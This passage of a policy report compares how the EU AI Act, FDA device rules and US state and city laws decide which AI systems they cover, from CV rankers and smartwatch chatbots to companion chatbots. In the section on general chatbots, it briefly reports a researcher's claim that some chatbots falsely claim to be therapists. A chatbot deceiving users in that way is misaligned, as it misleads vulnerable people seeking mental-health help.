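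Bundling doesn't help the company any more than splitting does, because the ranker would still have a listed purpose inside an office suite with a hundred unrelated features.

### The exception for secondary biometric features

In the part of Annex III on biometric categorisation, coverage does depend on whether a feature is secondary to something else. Biometric categorisation means assigning people to groups by their biometric data. It is a listed use if the AI infers a sensitive characteristic, such as ethnic origin or health, from that data. Article 3(40) excludes a system from this definition if it is "ancillary to another commercial service" and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons.

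Under recital 16, a minor feature qualifies for the exception only if it is intrinsically linked to the main service, meaning that for objective technical reasons nobody can use it without that service. The provider also must not have integrated the feature to avoid the Act. The recital gives the example of a filter in an online shop that analyses a customer's face or body to preview a product on them.

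The exception probably affects few products, because many such features don't infer anything sensitive. An optician's website that sorts faces by shape to suggest frames would be off the list even without the exception, as would a system that estimates age or gender. A cosmetics shop that detects a skin disease from a selfie to preview a concealer is a harder case. The preview is useless without the shop, but the shop would also have to show that it can't produce the preview without inferring the disease.

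The old US exemption for "ancillary" encryption was easier to meet in this respect. The encryption had to support the product's primary function, but the exporter didn't have to prove that the product couldn't work without it. Unlike OMB's exception for common commercial products, the European wording also includes a safeguard against bundling.

### Penalties for getting the classification wrong

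Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules, can re-examine a provider's use of the filter under Article 80. If an authority concludes that the system is high-risk, it can require the provider to comply and take corrective action. The European Commission says an authority can also impose penalties under Article 99 if it finds that the provider misclassified the system to get around the rules. Article 99 caps fines for breaching a provider's duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The cap for small and medium-sized firms is the lower of the two, and the July amendments extended this to somewhat larger companies called small mid-caps.

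An authority may struggle to prove circumvention when a system's correct classification is unclear. An early study by appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, suggests that such cases could be common. In *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), appliedAI examined 106 AI systems used in business functions. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk but could not classify the other 40%, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%.

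The sample wasn't random, and the study predates both the final Act and the Commission's examples, so it doesn't measure how much uncertainty remains. There is presumably less now, because a provider can find close matches for a CV parser or a ranker in recital 53 and the draft guidelines, though the maker of a summariser still has to guess whether it is covered.

The Commission's AI Office, rather than a national authority, will enforce the Act for many AI assistants. The July amendments give the AI Office exclusive power over systems built on a general-purpose model if the same corporate group developed both the model and the system. For example, an office suite that runs on its vendor's own model would normally come under the AI Office, while one that runs on a licensed model would come under national authorities. Exceptions include AI in products covered by Annex I and certain systems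 provided by financial institutions and police forces.

The AI Office can inspect premises, order a company to give access to its system, and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. A national authority that suspects a system that the office oversees can ask the office to act, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will. Employers and agencies that only use such a system stay under national supervision.

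### When a deployer becomes the provider

A general-purpose tool that is not high-risk can become high-risk later. Under Article 25(1), a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk. A deployer also takes on those duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

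An employer that sets up a general assistant to score every incoming CV has fairly clearly changed the assistant's purpose. A personnel officer who pastes in a few CVs and asks for the best is a harder case, because the intended purpose is what the provider specifies in its documents, and the officer hasn't changed any document or setting. If a single request counted as a change of purpose, thousands of employers could become providers without noticing, but if it didn't, an employer could rank every applicant by hand-typed request and never come under the provider's duties. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

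The original vendor stops being the provider of that system. Since July 2026, Article 25(2) has listed the help the vendor must give the new provider where relevant: technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and targeted access for testing. A vendor that refuses can now be fined. But the vendor doesn't have to provide this help if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one.

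A well-written exclusion therefore keeps a vendor's drafting assistant outside the high-risk category under paragraph 12 and removes the vendor's duty to help a customer who ignores the exclusion. An employer that turns the assistant into a CV ranker would then be responsible for documenting and testing a model it can't inspect. The employer might still invoke Article 25(4), which requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, because the exemption for vendors with a clear exclusion applies only to Article 25(2). But a vendor that has told its customers not to build such a system is unlikely to sign willingly, so the employer's safest course may be to stop using the ranker.

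## US medical software, judged function by function

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) divides a product into functions and regulates the ones that are medical devices, whatever the product's main purpose. Using AI doesn't make a function a device. The FDA "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", according to a passage quoted in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Innolitics.

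### The exclusions in section 520(o)

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device largely by intended use. An article is generally a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. That could take in a great deal of hospital software, so Congress narrowed the definition in December 2016. The 21st Century Cures Act added section 520(o), which excludes five kinds of software function:

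- administrative work, such as billing and scheduling
- encouraging a healthy lifestyle
- keeping electronic patient records
- storing, transferring and displaying medical data
- some decision support for health professionals

Most of these come with conditions. Wellness software, for instance, must be "unrelated to" diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease, according to the statute quoted in FDA's *General Wellness* (2026).

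The exclusions apply only to software. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), a law firm summary, notes that for wristbands and other hardware sold purely for wellness, the FDA relies on enforcement discretion, meaning it chooses not to enforce the device rules. This gives makers less security than the statute would, because the FDA can change its policy without Congress.

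### Several functions in one product

Under section 520(o)(2), the FDA may not regulate an excluded software function as a device just because it shares a product with a device function. When the agency assesses the device function, however, it may consider how the product's other functions affect that function. *Multiple Function Device Products* (FDA, 2020) extended this approach to hardware and to low-risk device functions that the agency doesn't review.

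A function is a distinct purpose of the product, so software that stores, transfers and analyses data has three functions. The maker first asks whether another function affects the safety or effectiveness of the one under review, then whether that effect could be harmful. For example, the maker checks whether the two functions share code, memory or a screen, and whether one supplies data to the other.

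The FDA gives the example of a phone app that detects skin cancer from photographs. The agency doesn't review the phone or its camera, but the app's maker must show that the pictures are good enough and that the phone can run the algorithm. The risk of blurred pictures doesn't make the camera a medical device, whereas under the EU AI Act a component can be high-risk because its failure would be dangerous.

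If the maker changes an unreviewed function after the product is on sale, it must work out whether the change could significantly affect the device function, and it may need to make a new submission to the FDA.

One drawback is that a product with FDA clearance may include functions the agency has never assessed. The FDA intends to make this clear in its public summary of the review, but a customer who sees "FDA cleared" on a box could easily assume the clearance covers everything inside.

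### Advice to health professionals

Decision support is software that helps someone choose a diagnosis or treatment. In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency explains the four criteria that a function must meet to stay outside device law:

1. The maker doesn't intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from a sensor system.
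2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that the maker doesn't intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

The first criterion depends on the kind of data. A single laboratory glucose result is medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two. Software that interprets an X-ray is a device, while software that summarises the radiologist's written findings may not be.

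The fourth criterion, like OMB's test, depends on the software's role in a decision, but the role that counts is the one the maker intends. The FDA recommends that makers meet the criterion by describing in plain language the software's inputs, its method, the data behind that method and the validation results. It also recommends that the software point out missing patient information.

Two of the FDA's examples show how much the explanation matters. Both are tools that rank treatments using a database of clinical studies. The cancer tool isn't a device because it supplies the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The depression tool does neither, so it is a device. Its maker could take it outside device law by adding that information, which would also help the doctor.

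An explanation can't keep software from being a device if it is used in an emergency, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the explanation. The FDA also cites automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which gets worse under time pressure. Software that detects possible sepsis and sounds an alarm is therefore a device even if it uses only the patient's records.

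This criterion is hard to apply to language models. The FDA wants a doctor to be able to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient. A model can list convincing reasons, but they may not reflect how it arrived at the recommendation. The maker could argue that a doctor who can check the advice against a cited guideline has reviewed its basis. The FDA's guidance has no example that settles this, and it mentions AI only as one of several methods.

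### What changed in January 2026

On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on decision support and its 2019 guidance on general wellness. It reissued the new decision support guidance on 29 January with a minor correction. Neither of the new documents is binding.

The FDA still considers decision support software that gives a single recommendation to be a device, because a specific diagnosis or treatment directive fails the third criterion. The main change is that the agency won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the function meets the other criteria. Its examples include software that recommends a particular antibiotic and software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease. The agency still oversees software that predicts a heart attack within the next 24 hours.

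The weakness of this policy is that the maker decides first whether there is only one appropriate option. If the maker is wrong, the FDA may not find out before doctors start using the software.

The wellness guidance changed more visibly. The FDA may now treat estimates of blood pressure, blood glucose or oxygen saturation from a non-invasive sensor as wellness information, if the maker intends them solely for wellness use. The product must not guide medical treatment or replace an authorised device. If its numbers look like clinical ones, the maker must have validated them, though its own testing can be enough. The product may also suggest that the user see a health professional, as long as it doesn't name a disease, call the reading abnormal or use a clinical threshold.

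Law firms disagree about how large these changes are. McGuireWoods' *Signaling More Flexibility, FDA Says More Wearable Devices Qualify for General Wellness* describes a material expansion of the features that may avoid device regulation, and Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) calls the changes a significant shift. But Honigman's *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* argues that they are not wholesale revisions. Honigman is right about the legal structure, since the statute and its four criteria are the same as before, but the change is large for a company that wants to add blood pressure readings to a wristband.

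Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said the changes were meant to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", according to Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. They noted that the agency hadn't sought public comment first, which was unusual for changes of this size, and thought the disclosures in the 2022 guidance had been virtually impossible to make. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that other critics of the 2022 guidance, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that it imposed conditions without a clear basis in the statute.

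### A smartwatch with three features

Consider a smartwatch with a step counter, an alert for irregular heart rhythm and a chatbot that answers health questions.

The step counter is not a device if the maker sells it for tracking exercise, but another function that uses the same data can be one. In one of the FDA's examples, software uses the daily steps of a patient with chronic lung disease to suggest follow-up options to a doctor. That function is excluded from the device definition as decision support if the software explains its suggestions well enough. If it sent the same suggestions to the patient, it would meet the definition, because the exclusion covers only advice to professionals.

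The heart-rhythm alert is a device because it analyses a signal from a sensor and gives the result to the wearer. Cautious wording wouldn't change this. The FDA treats software as a device even if it examines only five successive intervals between heartbeats, reports a "possible" irregularity and recommends more tests.

A vaguer notice is harder to classify. The watch might tell the wearer that their pulse was outside its usual range and that a check-up may be helpful. If the notice named no condition and the watch didn't keep monitoring for one, the feature might qualify as a wellness function. The maker could then sell it without review, but the wearer would learn less about what might be wrong.

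The chatbot's status depends on what the watchmaker intends it to do. If it is meant to give tips on sleep and exercise, it is a wellness product. In 2024 Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature that gives users personalised wellness recommendations. The company said the feature needed no premarket submission, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. If the watchmaker promotes the chatbot for deciding whether chest pain needs emergency care, the chatbot is a device.

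Many conversations would fall between these cases. A wearer might ask what atrial fibrillation is, which they could look up in an encyclopedia, and then ask, "Do I have it?" The maker can't easily allow the first kind of question and exclude the second without limiting what the chatbot will discuss.

The FDA would therefore review the alert, and the chatbot too if its purpose is medical, but not the step counter. Even if the chatbot is only for wellness, the FDA could ask whether it delays the alert or covers it on the screen. The FDA could probably also ask what happens if the chatbot tells a worried wearer to ignore the alert, because it expects makers to consider how people will act when they use the functions together.

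### Selling a medical reading as wellness

In July 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to Whoop, which makes fitness bands, over a feature that estimated blood pressure. Whoop presented it as a wellness feature, but the FDA considered blood-pressure estimates inherently tied to diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so it treated the feature as an unauthorised medical device.

Six months later, the FDA's new guidance gave an example of an acceptable wellness product: a wrist-worn device that estimates blood pressure to assess "activity and recovery", provided the maker has validated the values. Congress hadn't changed the statute in between, so a test based on intended use evidently leaves the agency a lot of room to change its position.

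The FDA reasons that measuring blood pressure with light poses little danger to the wearer. That is true of the sensor, but a falsely reassuring number could lead someone with high blood pressure to put off seeing a doctor. The requirement to validate the values only partly addresses this risk, because the agency doesn't intend to examine low-risk wellness products before sale and might not discover poor testing until users complain.

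A maker can't avoid regulation with a disclaimer alone, because the FDA also looks at advertising, the user interface and what the product does. Wellness claims also don't help a product that is physically risky. The agency gives the example of a glucose sensor that uses tiny needles and warns people with diabetes not to use it. Its claims are acceptable, but the wellness policy doesn't apply because the sensor pierces the skin.

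The guidance is less clear about whether products can name diseases. It disqualifies products that refer to specific diseases, yet it also accepts a claim that exercise may help reduce the risk of high blood pressure. The FDA probably meant the stricter rule for products that report bodily measurements, since the rule appears in that part of the guidance, but the agency doesn't say so.

### General chatbots that give medical answers

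MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude don't fall under the FDA's oversight, although people ask them medical questions. A company that doesn't offer its chatbot for diagnosis or treatment can argue that it never intended those uses. The FDA's January guidance documents contain nothing like the European Commission's presumption about broad marketing. A watchmaker's chatbot could therefore be a device while a general chatbot that gives the same answer about chest pain is not.

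Critics want the FDA to look beyond marketing. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that commercial chatbots are among the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. At an FDA advisory meeting in 2025, the researcher William Agnew cited a study in which nearly a quarter of language-model users reported using one for mental health, though that figure doesn't measure how often the use causes harm. Agnew also said some chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. The FDA already counts a product's user interface as evidence of intended use, so it might count such a claim too.

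Industry responds that the FDA must keep to the definition of a device that Congress wrote. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the agency not to use "device" for tools outside that definition. A further, practical objection is that a chatbot people use for recipes and homework would be hard to assess as a medical product.

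The Chamber was responding to a discussion paper the FDA published in August 2026. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that the agency is considering ranking generative AI functions on two scales. One runs from giving information to acting autonomously, and the other measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output. According to Innolitics, adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't make advice count as less directive, and the agency would judge long conversations by how they realistically develop.

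These scales would follow risk more closely than marketing does, but they apply only to functions that are already devices. The paper doesn't settle which functions those are, as the law firm Covington points out in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA does list unclear boundaries of intended use among the risks of generative AI, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). The agency says on its web page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that it is not proposing any policy change or addressing whether it would need new legal powers. It received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional association for regulatory specialists.

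A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that by September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none with generative AI. Innolitics reports that the agency cleared a language-model function from UpDoc in December 2025. The two accounts may differ over what counts as generative AI, because Innolitics describes UpDoc's product as a conversation built around a fixed protocol.

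Suzanne Levy Friedman, a partner at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". She said developers are concentrating on work such as administration until the agency clarifies what it will require.

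## State and city laws on automated decisions

Two employers can license the same applicant-ranking software and have different legal duties, because one rejects people on the ranking alone and the other hardly uses it. New York City, Colorado and California each have rules that depend on how large a role the software plays in a decision. Their thresholds differ considerably, and only New York City's rules have applied for long enough to produce much evidence.

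### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in late 2021 to regulate "automated employment decision tools". Gibson Dunn's *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* reprints the definition. A tool meets it only if it is a computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, and issues a simplified output such as a score or recommendation. The employer must also be using that output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" about employment.

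An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year for differences in outcomes by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The law doesn't limit how unequal the results may be, and it places no duties on the vendor. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) points out that the law doesn't specify whether violations are counted per system, per applicant or per job posting.

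Read alone, "substantially assist" could cover a ranking that a recruiter takes seriously along with several other things. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection ruled out that reading in its final rules of April 2023. As the law firm Perkins Coie explains, the phrase now covers only three situations:

- The employer relies solely on the output and considers no other factors.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
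- The employer uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human decisions.

Proskauer's *New Proposed Rules on New York City Law* (2022) described the proposed rules as narrowing some of the law's broader wording. The employment lawyers Ray and Paretti (2022) welcomed the proposal as "much-needed clarity". The law took effect on 5 July 2023.

The second situation is easy to manipulate. Suppose an employer weights a software score at 40%, experience at 30% and an interview at 30%. The law covers the tool because the score is the heaviest criterion. If the employer then combines experience and the interview into one criterion called "human assessment", worth 60%, the score is no longer the heaviest, although every applicant gets the same result as before. The rule doesn't specify how finely an employer must divide its criteria. Many employers presumably never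 assign percentages, so a score's weight depends largely on how they describe their own process.

Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, says the law doesn't apply as long as human managers play the predominant role. That is roughly right for the second situation but too generous for the first, because a manager can play the predominant role in choosing among the finalists after software alone has rejected everyone else.

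### Colorado's 2024 Act and its replacement

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205, had a lower threshold. It treated an AI system as high-risk if the system made, or was a "substantial factor" in making, a consequential decision about something such as a job, a loan or a home. A factor was substantial if an AI system generated it, it helped make the decision and it could alter the outcome. A score that carried only a tenth of the weight could meet that test, because it could change the result for a borderline applicant.

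Colorado's 2024 AI Act never took effect. It was due to start on 30 June 2026, but a federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April while a legal challenge was pending (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Many technology companies had warned that its requirements would drive firms out of the state, according to the law firm Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that a pending challenge by the AI company xAI could delay that date.

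The new law has lighter duties. Lawmakers dropped impact assessments and the duty to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, among other requirements (Morrison Foerster, 2026). A deployer must instead tell people that it uses the technology. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain the technology's role within 30 days. That person can also ask to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision, where this is commercially reasonable.

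The law covers technology, whether or not it is AI, that someone uses to "materially influence" a consequential decision. The output must be more than a minimal factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count.

This test may be slightly narrower than the 2024 one, which required only that a factor could alter the outcome. If a score confirms what a recruiter had already concluded, an employer could argue that the score didn't affect the decision. The applicant could reply that the definition also includes "meaningfully altering how" someone makes the decision. Colorado's attorney general may settle such questions through rules with presumptions and examples.

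A developer has to give an employer documentation only if the technology was marketed, configured, contracted or licensed for consequential decisions. An employer that uses a general-purpose assistant to rank applicants could therefore owe them explanations without being entitled to the developer's help, much as it could under the EU AI Act.

### California's test of human involvement

California's rules are part of its privacy regulations, which the California Privacy Protection Agency finished in 2025. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

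According to the National Law Review, the rules define automated decision-making technology as technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace, or "substantially replace", human decision-making. "Substantially replace" is narrower than it sounds, because it means using the technology's output to make a decision "without human involvement".

The test depends mostly on how the rules define human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. So the rules cover a tool if a manager just clicks "approve" on every recommendation, but not if the manager studies each case properly, even if the manager nearly always agrees with the tool.

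A business that uses covered technology for a significant decision, such as one on lending, housing or employment, must assess the privacy risks and notify people beforehand. It must also generally let them opt out and get information about how it used the technology.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024) set a much broader test than the final rules. It covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, meaning that its output is a key factor. A credit score that strongly influenced an attentive loan officer would have met the draft test but doesn't meet the final one. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog objected that the agency had significantly narrowed the rules to reduce business costs, although voters had given it broad authority.

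### Calculators, databases and spreadsheets

Colorado's 2024 Act listed ordinary technologies, such as calculators, databases, spell-checkers and spreadsheets, that were not high-risk unless they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. The list probably changed very little, because the exclusion applied only to products that weren't high-risk in the first place. Its main value was to reassure people who used these products in ordinary ways.

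The Colorado General Assembly kept a similar list in the 2026 law but removed the "unless" clause. Calculators, databases and spell-checkers are now outside the definition of automated decision-making technology, whatever they are used for. Spreadsheets are outside it only if they require human analysis and don't use machine learning or language models.

Suppose two landlords score prospective tenants in a spreadsheet and consider the score along with references. One uses a fixed formula and the other uses a machine-learning add-in that produces the same scores, so tenants get the same treatment. The first spreadsheet is probably excluded, while the second is covered if the score affects who gets the flat. If the first landlord rejected everyone below 70 without considering anything else, the exclusion might not apply, because it's doubtful that reading a score counts as human analysis.

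The exclusion for databases has no conditions, and a hiring platform normally runs on a database, so a vendor might claim the exclusion for the whole platform. The better reading is that the exclusion covers the stored records but not the software that ranks them, though the law doesn't say this explicitly.

California's list of excluded tools resembles the one in Colorado's 2024 Act. Spreadsheets, calculators and the other listed tools are excluded only if they don't replace human decision-making. In an early draft, the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) gave the example of a business that uses spreadsheet formulas to decide which employees to dismiss, a use the rules would have covered. The final text omits the example, but a spreadsheet can still be covered, according to the National Law Review.

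The California Privacy Protection Agency defended this condition in *FSOR Appendix B*, its replies to public comments. One commenter had argued that a decision based solely on a calculator might be unwise but shouldn't be regulated. The agency answered that without the condition, businesses could use the listed tools to get around the rules.

### Two hundred applicants and a recruiter who reads twenty

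Suppose a machine-learning tool ranks 200 job applicants. The recruiter reads the top 20 applications and invites five people to interview. The other 180 applicants receive rejections, though nobody has opened their applications.

In New York, the ranking was the only factor in rejecting those 180 people, which fits the first of the three situations. Local Law 144 applies to tools that screen candidates out at any point in the process, so the employer could argue only weakly that the one decision was whom to hire and that a human made it.

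Colorado's new law would cover the tool too, because the law lists ranking as an example of affecting an outcome, and a low rank here ends an applicant's chances. The 2024 Act would also have covered it.

Under California's test, there was human involvement in the decisions on the top 20 applications, because the recruiter analysed them, but none in the decisions on the other 180. The California Privacy Protection Agency seems unlikely to accept an employer's argument that leaving an application unread isn't a decision. It refused to exempt the keyword searches that recruiters use to narrow a pool, and it said the rules would apply if a business used such software to make a significant decision without human involvement. Since the employer can't know in advance who will be in the top 20, it would in practice have to notify all 200.

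The answers diverge if the recruiter reads everything, which at five minutes an application would take about 17 hours.

| Law | Recruiter reads only the top 20 | Recruiter reads all 200; ranking counts most | Recruiter reads all 200; ranking counts less than experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Probably covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Covered | Covered | Probably covered |
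| California | Probably covered for the 180 | Not covered | Not covered |

The last column assumes that the ranking still affects who gets an interview and that the recruiter never lets it overrule a conclusion based on other factors. The EU AI Act would treat the tool as high-risk in all three cases because its provider intends it to rank applicants. A rejected applicant can't tell which case applies, since the employer may send the same email in each.

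### What missing notices in New York can't show

Wright and colleagues tried to measure how many employers complied with Local Law 144. They drew a random sample of 391 employers, mostly from firms that had recently hired Cornell University graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 student investigators searched the employers' websites and their pages on two job sites, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

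The study found 18 posted audits and 13 notices to candidates. Of these, 14 audits and 12 notices came from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time.

The remaining 373 employers, which had no posted audit, weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some may have been complying because they didn't use a hiring tool, gave its score too little weight for the law to apply, or posted an audit where the students couldn't find it. Others may have been unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, or hiding an audit with bad results. Missing notices are even harder to interpret, because an employer may send the notice after someone applies, and the students didn't submit applications.

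Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Anywhere from none to nearly all of the 373 employers could be in breach, and only the employers have the facts that would narrow the range. When the researchers asked, 26 employers replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. One employer had posted an audit with a disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered. Others had posted statements that they didn't rely solely on such tools, which isn't enough to exempt them from the law.

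The audits that employers did post may give too favourable a picture. Auditors calculate an impact ratio by dividing one group's selection or scoring rate by that of the most favoured group. US employers commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the study were below 0.8. Yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools, perhaps most, fall below that threshold, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This suggests that employers with bad results are keeping them private, though the posted audits can't prove it.

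Gerchick and colleagues (2025) later collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports, not many more than the earlier search. The same explanations could account for this number.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, and 75% of those about hiring tools never reached the department that enforces the law, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

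This is good evidence that the department's reviews were poor, but we can learn little from it about employers that posted nothing. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits. These were the employers most likely to accept that the law applied to them.

The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The lack of evidence isn't reassuring, since few complaints would arrive, whatever the level of compliance, if most calls were misdirected and applicants couldn't tell how much a score had counted. The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Its commitments include interviewing employers and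 watching demonstrations of their tools, which could show how much a score counts. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave the department no power to look for such violations, but the Comptroller concluded that it did.

Enforcement may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has become more aggressive under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, and has more money and staff. The paper describes the department's work in general, so it is only weak evidence that the department will pay more attention to hiring tools.

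### Narrow tests and broad ones

Businesses argued for a narrow test in comments to the California Privacy Protection Agency. They warned that a broad definition would cover tools companies have used for decades, such as software that analyses employees' performance or works out who qualifies for a routine bonus. Some wanted the rules to cover only fully automated decisions. The agency accepted part of this reasoning, since it regards decisions made without human involvement as riskier.

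A narrow test also gives employers a reason to rely less on software. Wright and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and one company told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. Under a broad test, an employer that glances at a score and usually ignores it might have to pay for the same audit as one that rejects applicants automatically.

Worker and civil-rights advocates responded that human review doesn't remove the risk, because reviewers are prone to automation bias. They told the agency that businesses had already used token human involvement to avoid Local Law 144, and asked it to require that reviewers have enough time and resources. The agency replied that its rules already require these, because a reviewer can't analyse an output without them. That interpretation is sensible, but to enforce it the agency would have to find out how long a reviewer spent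 on each case.

The advocates' stronger argument is that outsiders can't check a narrow test. NYSSCPA (2024), an accountants' society, quotes Jacob Metcalf, one of the researchers on the New York study, as saying that employers have "almost unlimited discretion" over whether the law applies to them. It also quotes Ben Fichter, whose firm audits hiring tools, as saying that many employers consider themselves outside the law because their tool doesn't entirely replace human decision-making. Those employers are misreading the law, which can also cover tools that assist a decision, but nobody is likely to correct them.

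Wright and colleagues propose tying coverage to the system's purpose. The law would then apply to any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, whatever the employer claims to do with it. A regulator could check a system's purpose much more easily, but employers would lose the incentive to rely less on the score. A compromise would require a short public notice from every employer that uses such a system and reserve the costly audit for those that rely heavily on the score. An employer without a notice would then either have no such system or be breaking the law, and a regulator could find out which by asking vendors for their customer lists.

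Colorado's new law doesn't go that far. Deployers must keep records for three years and explain the technology's role to people they turn down, but only if the technology materially influenced the decision. An employer that decides its tool had no such influence doesn't have to record why. The attorney general alone enforces these duties, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. Still, the lower threshold leaves employers with fewer plausible reasons to consider themselves exempt.

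## State laws on companion chatbots

A companion chatbot is a program that people talk to as they might to a friend or partner. The maker of Replika, one of the best known, advertises it as "a friend to do life with". By July 2026, twelve states had passed laws on these chatbots, according to *AI Companion Legislation in the United States* by Irvin, Bhargava and Knox. The states targeted much the same products but set different tests for what is covered, so their laws can be compared unusually directly.

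The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) opens by accepting that companion chatbots can offer accessible emotional support, but it also lists lawmakers' concerns about emotional dependency, sexual material and conversations that reinforce thoughts of suicide, especially among minors. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) reports 13 lawsuits by March 2026, most of them from parents whose children had harmed themselves or tried to after talking to chatbots.

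The laws place duties on the operator, the firm that makes the chatbot available. Operators must generally disclose that the chatbot isn't human and have a procedure for referring suicidal users to a crisis line. Minors get extra protection. In Washington, for instance, an operator must try to stop its chatbot from acting hurt when a child wants to end a conversation.

### The operative words

| State | Operative words | In force | Who can sue |
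|---|---|---|---|
| New York | "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" | November 2025 | Attorney general |
| California | "capable of meeting a user's social needs" | January 2026 | Injured users |
| Washington | "able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions" | January 2027 | Attorney general and injured users |
| Connecticut | As in Washington, with more exclusions | January 2027 | Attorney general |

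California's 2025 law SB 243 defines companion chatbots in *Business and Professions Code section 22601*. The definition covers AI systems that hold conversations in ordinary language, give adaptive, human-like responses and are capable of meeting social needs. This is a capability test, but unlike the capability thresholds for powerful models, it doesn't specify a measurement, and the statute doesn't define "social needs".

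The definition also mentions human-like features and an ability to sustain a relationship, but it introduces them with "including by", so they could be requirements or just examples of how a chatbot might meet social needs. Perkins Coie's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect* treats them as requirements. On that reading, a chatbot that doesn't sustain a relationship across several conversations is outside the law. If they are only examples, the law could cover a chatbot that keeps no memory from one day to the next, because it might still meet a lonely person's social needs for an evening.

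Perkins Coie also describes the covered chatbots as "designed to" engage users in ways that can meet social or emotional needs. The words "designed to" aren't in the statute, and they would turn a test of what a chatbot can do into a test of what its maker intended. A company that relied on them might wrongly conclude that the law didn't cover its product because it never intended the product to meet those needs.

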